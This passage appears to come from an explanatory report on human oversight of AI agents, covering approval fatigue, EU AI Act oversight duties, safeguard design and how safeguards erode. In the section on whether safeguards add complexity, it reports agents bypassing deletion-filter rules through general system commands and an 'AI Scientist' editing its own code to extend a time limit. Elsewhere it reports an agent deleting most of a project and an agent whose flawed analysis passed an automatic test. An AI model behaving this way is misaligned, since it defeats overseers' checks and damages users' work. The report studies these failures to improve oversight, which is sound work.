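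Even with the conventional request, these volunteers refused far more unsafe actions than Anthropic's testers did, probably in part because half of the requests they saw were unsafe, so they had reason to stay alert. Unsafe requests are presumably much rarer in ordinary work. If one request in 1,000 were unsafe, each took 16 seconds and people caught 13.6 percent of the unsafe ones, they would spend about 33 hours reviewing requests for each unsafe one they caught.

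People also cannot review changes carefully enough and fast enough to keep up with fast agents. If each decision takes 33 seconds, checking 600 changes a minute would take about 330 people working without a break. A company could instead ask someone to approve the plan for the whole job and inspect a sample of the results.

Repeated approvals may also reflect fatigue, habit or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust, according to *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of how software practitioners make these decisions. Even trained people with clear authority to stop may not do so. *The Law of Stop* (2026) gives the example of airline pilots, who must break off an unstable approach to landing and try again, but do so in only about 3 percent of cases.

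### What oversight requires

Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, that a pause button or an approval request often gives only the appearance of supervision. For oversight to be effective, they say, people need to know what an agent can and cannot do, see what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to intervene in time. Intervention depends on the other three conditions, but Passi and Singh found that companies building agents tend to concentrate on it, partly because a confirmation request is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work.

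They spent time in a biology laboratory that was testing coding agents. One agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then combined those averages, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer passed the automatic test, and the researchers found the error only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

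Such a review takes time. In a study that Passi and Singh cite, a team of five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one geography question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log ran to 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Passi and Singh therefore want the companies that build agents to show people the few signs that matter for a task. One of the biologists used a graph of a fly's left and right legs. If the lines did not rise and fall alternately, he knew at a glance that something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

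Passi and Singh also want organizations that use agents to give supervisors time, training and the authority to halt the work. They defend deliberate "friction", points where work slows so that people can examine it. Their evidence comes mainly from one laboratory and some interviews, so it illustrates how oversight fails but doesn't measure how often. The studies of approval support their main point, but show that friction has to be selective, because people stop paying attention when an agent asks for approval too often.

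Some settings may not allow enough time for any review. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, discussed 15 trials of face recognition by police in South Wales, which produced 234 correct matches and 2,451 false alarms. Officers at a public event can check each alarm before they act, but an officer facing someone who may be armed cannot check the same alarm from a body camera first. Dietterich concluded that organizations should not use AI where the people around it cannot work reliably.

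### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, interpret its output and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. For some uses of remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions. Article 26 requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

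These duties cover much of what Passi and Singh ask for, but Article 14 sets no minimum time between a warning and irreversible harm. A company could give its staff a working stop button and still end up with 15,000 wrong records. The article also applies only to uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, so many agents that write code or sort email would fall outside it.

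Article 14 does not yet apply to these systems. The duties for listed uses such as recruitment were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Do these safeguards add complexity?

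Safeguards for agents can add complexity, as Perrow warned, or remove it, as his critics recommended, so both sides of the redundancy dispute have a point.

Filters meant to recognize dangerous commands support Perrow's objection. Zhong and colleagues found that one popular coding agent had 122 such rules in 5,600 lines of code. Agents could still get around such rules because there are so many ways to delete a file. In 77 of the 290 reports, an agent used general system commands to do what the rules for its own tools were meant to prevent. Passi and Singh describe a similar problem with a time limit in Sakana AI's "AI Scientist", a system that runs experiments. When an experiment ran too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

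Undo can also have hidden interactions. Waghmare and Sufi tested a standard way to reverse a saved change in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, and found that it didn't restore everything when the agent had saved the change in the middle of merging two versions. Cordon sits between the agent and all the agent's tools, so a fault in Cordon could affect every tool.

Removing an ability, by contrast, usually makes a system simpler. If an agent has no key that can delete a database, it needs no filter to recognize deletion commands, and nobody has to predict why it might try to delete one. Separate accounts and a plain limit on changes have the same advantage if the agent cannot alter them. Holding changes back adds a component, but it can replace many rules because it works the same way whichever command the agent uses. Perrow's objection therefore applies most to safeguards that judge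 each action and least to those that cut a connection. Cutting connections still takes work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because staff have to configure each new capability.

### The cost of slowing down

People often use agents for their speed. At 600 records a minute, a job of 600,000 records takes less than 17 hours, but at 60 a minute it takes almost seven days. The delay can be much smaller if people approve only a few actions. In the tests of Cordon, waiting for approval and checking the work raised the average task time from about 26 seconds to 31. When the system simply rejected risky tasks, the average fell to 24 seconds because the agents stopped earlier.

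Delay can also cause harm when a threat moves quickly, which was why CrowdStrike did not release updates like its faulty one in stages. Suppose a security company protects a million computers, and one update in 500 crashes every computer that installs it. Sending each update to 10 percent of the computers and waiting two hours would spare the other 900,000 from a bad one, preventing an average of 1,800 crashes per update. If a crash and a break-in are equally harmful, the wait is worthwhile when an attack breaks into 500 unprotected computers an hour, because it allows 1,000 break-ins. At 2,000 an hour, it allows 4,000 and does more harm than good.

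The best delay therefore depends on the threat, and an organization may need different rules for different actions. Automatically disconnecting one suspicious computer is fairly safe because staff can reconnect it, but changing the software on all the organization's computers is much harder to undo.

Competition makes these drawbacks harder to accept. A company that slows its agents loses output every day, while a rival that does not may go years without a serious accident. Anthropic says that business users of its automated checker produce about 25 percent more code changes than others. The teams that adopted it may have differed in other ways, but managers who see this figure will find individual approvals hard to defend. A rule that binds every competitor removes this disadvantage. The trading halts of 2010, for example, applied on all US exchanges at once.

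### How safeguards wear away

Safeguards can also weaken without anyone deciding to abandon them. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. Zhong and colleagues describe a Cursor user who turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

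In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of the normalization of deviance, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed from the Challenger disaster. Her idea resembles Cook and Rasmussen's account of how people come to accept crossing a safety margin. Barkett and colleagues identify four causes: pressure to produce, false confidence from past success, divisions within an organization that keep warnings from the people who could act on them, and outside overseers who lose their independence.

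Their clearest example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and 2019. Boeing first designed software to push the aircraft's nose down in rare situations, then gave it more power and let it depend on a single sensor. Each change passed an assessment, and Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis for the regulator.

Serious failures are rare, so managers can easily become overconfident after removing a check. If removing it creates a 2 percent chance of disaster each month, the company still has a 78 percent chance of getting through the first year without one. Managers could take that year as proof that they never needed the check.

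Barkett and colleagues argue that all four causes are already at work in the leading AI companies, but they offer little direct measurement of this. They chose their three historical cases, which also include Three Mile Island, because investigators had documented the failures thoroughly. They acknowledge that such cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in disaster. The figures on Claude Code's permission rules are better evidence that people loosen safeguards, though they concern individual users and include rules that may be safe.

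To slow the erosion, Barkett and colleagues recommend that safety staff report to managers who are not responsible for release dates, and that companies answer safety objections in writing. They also want an anonymous, no-blame system for reporting incidents, like the one in US aviation. For agents, such reports could include times when someone raised a limit or switched off a check and nothing went wrong, which accident records leave out. Companies could also make exceptions temporary. In the design for server agents, an approval covers one exact action and then expires, so anyone who needs another exception has to ask again.
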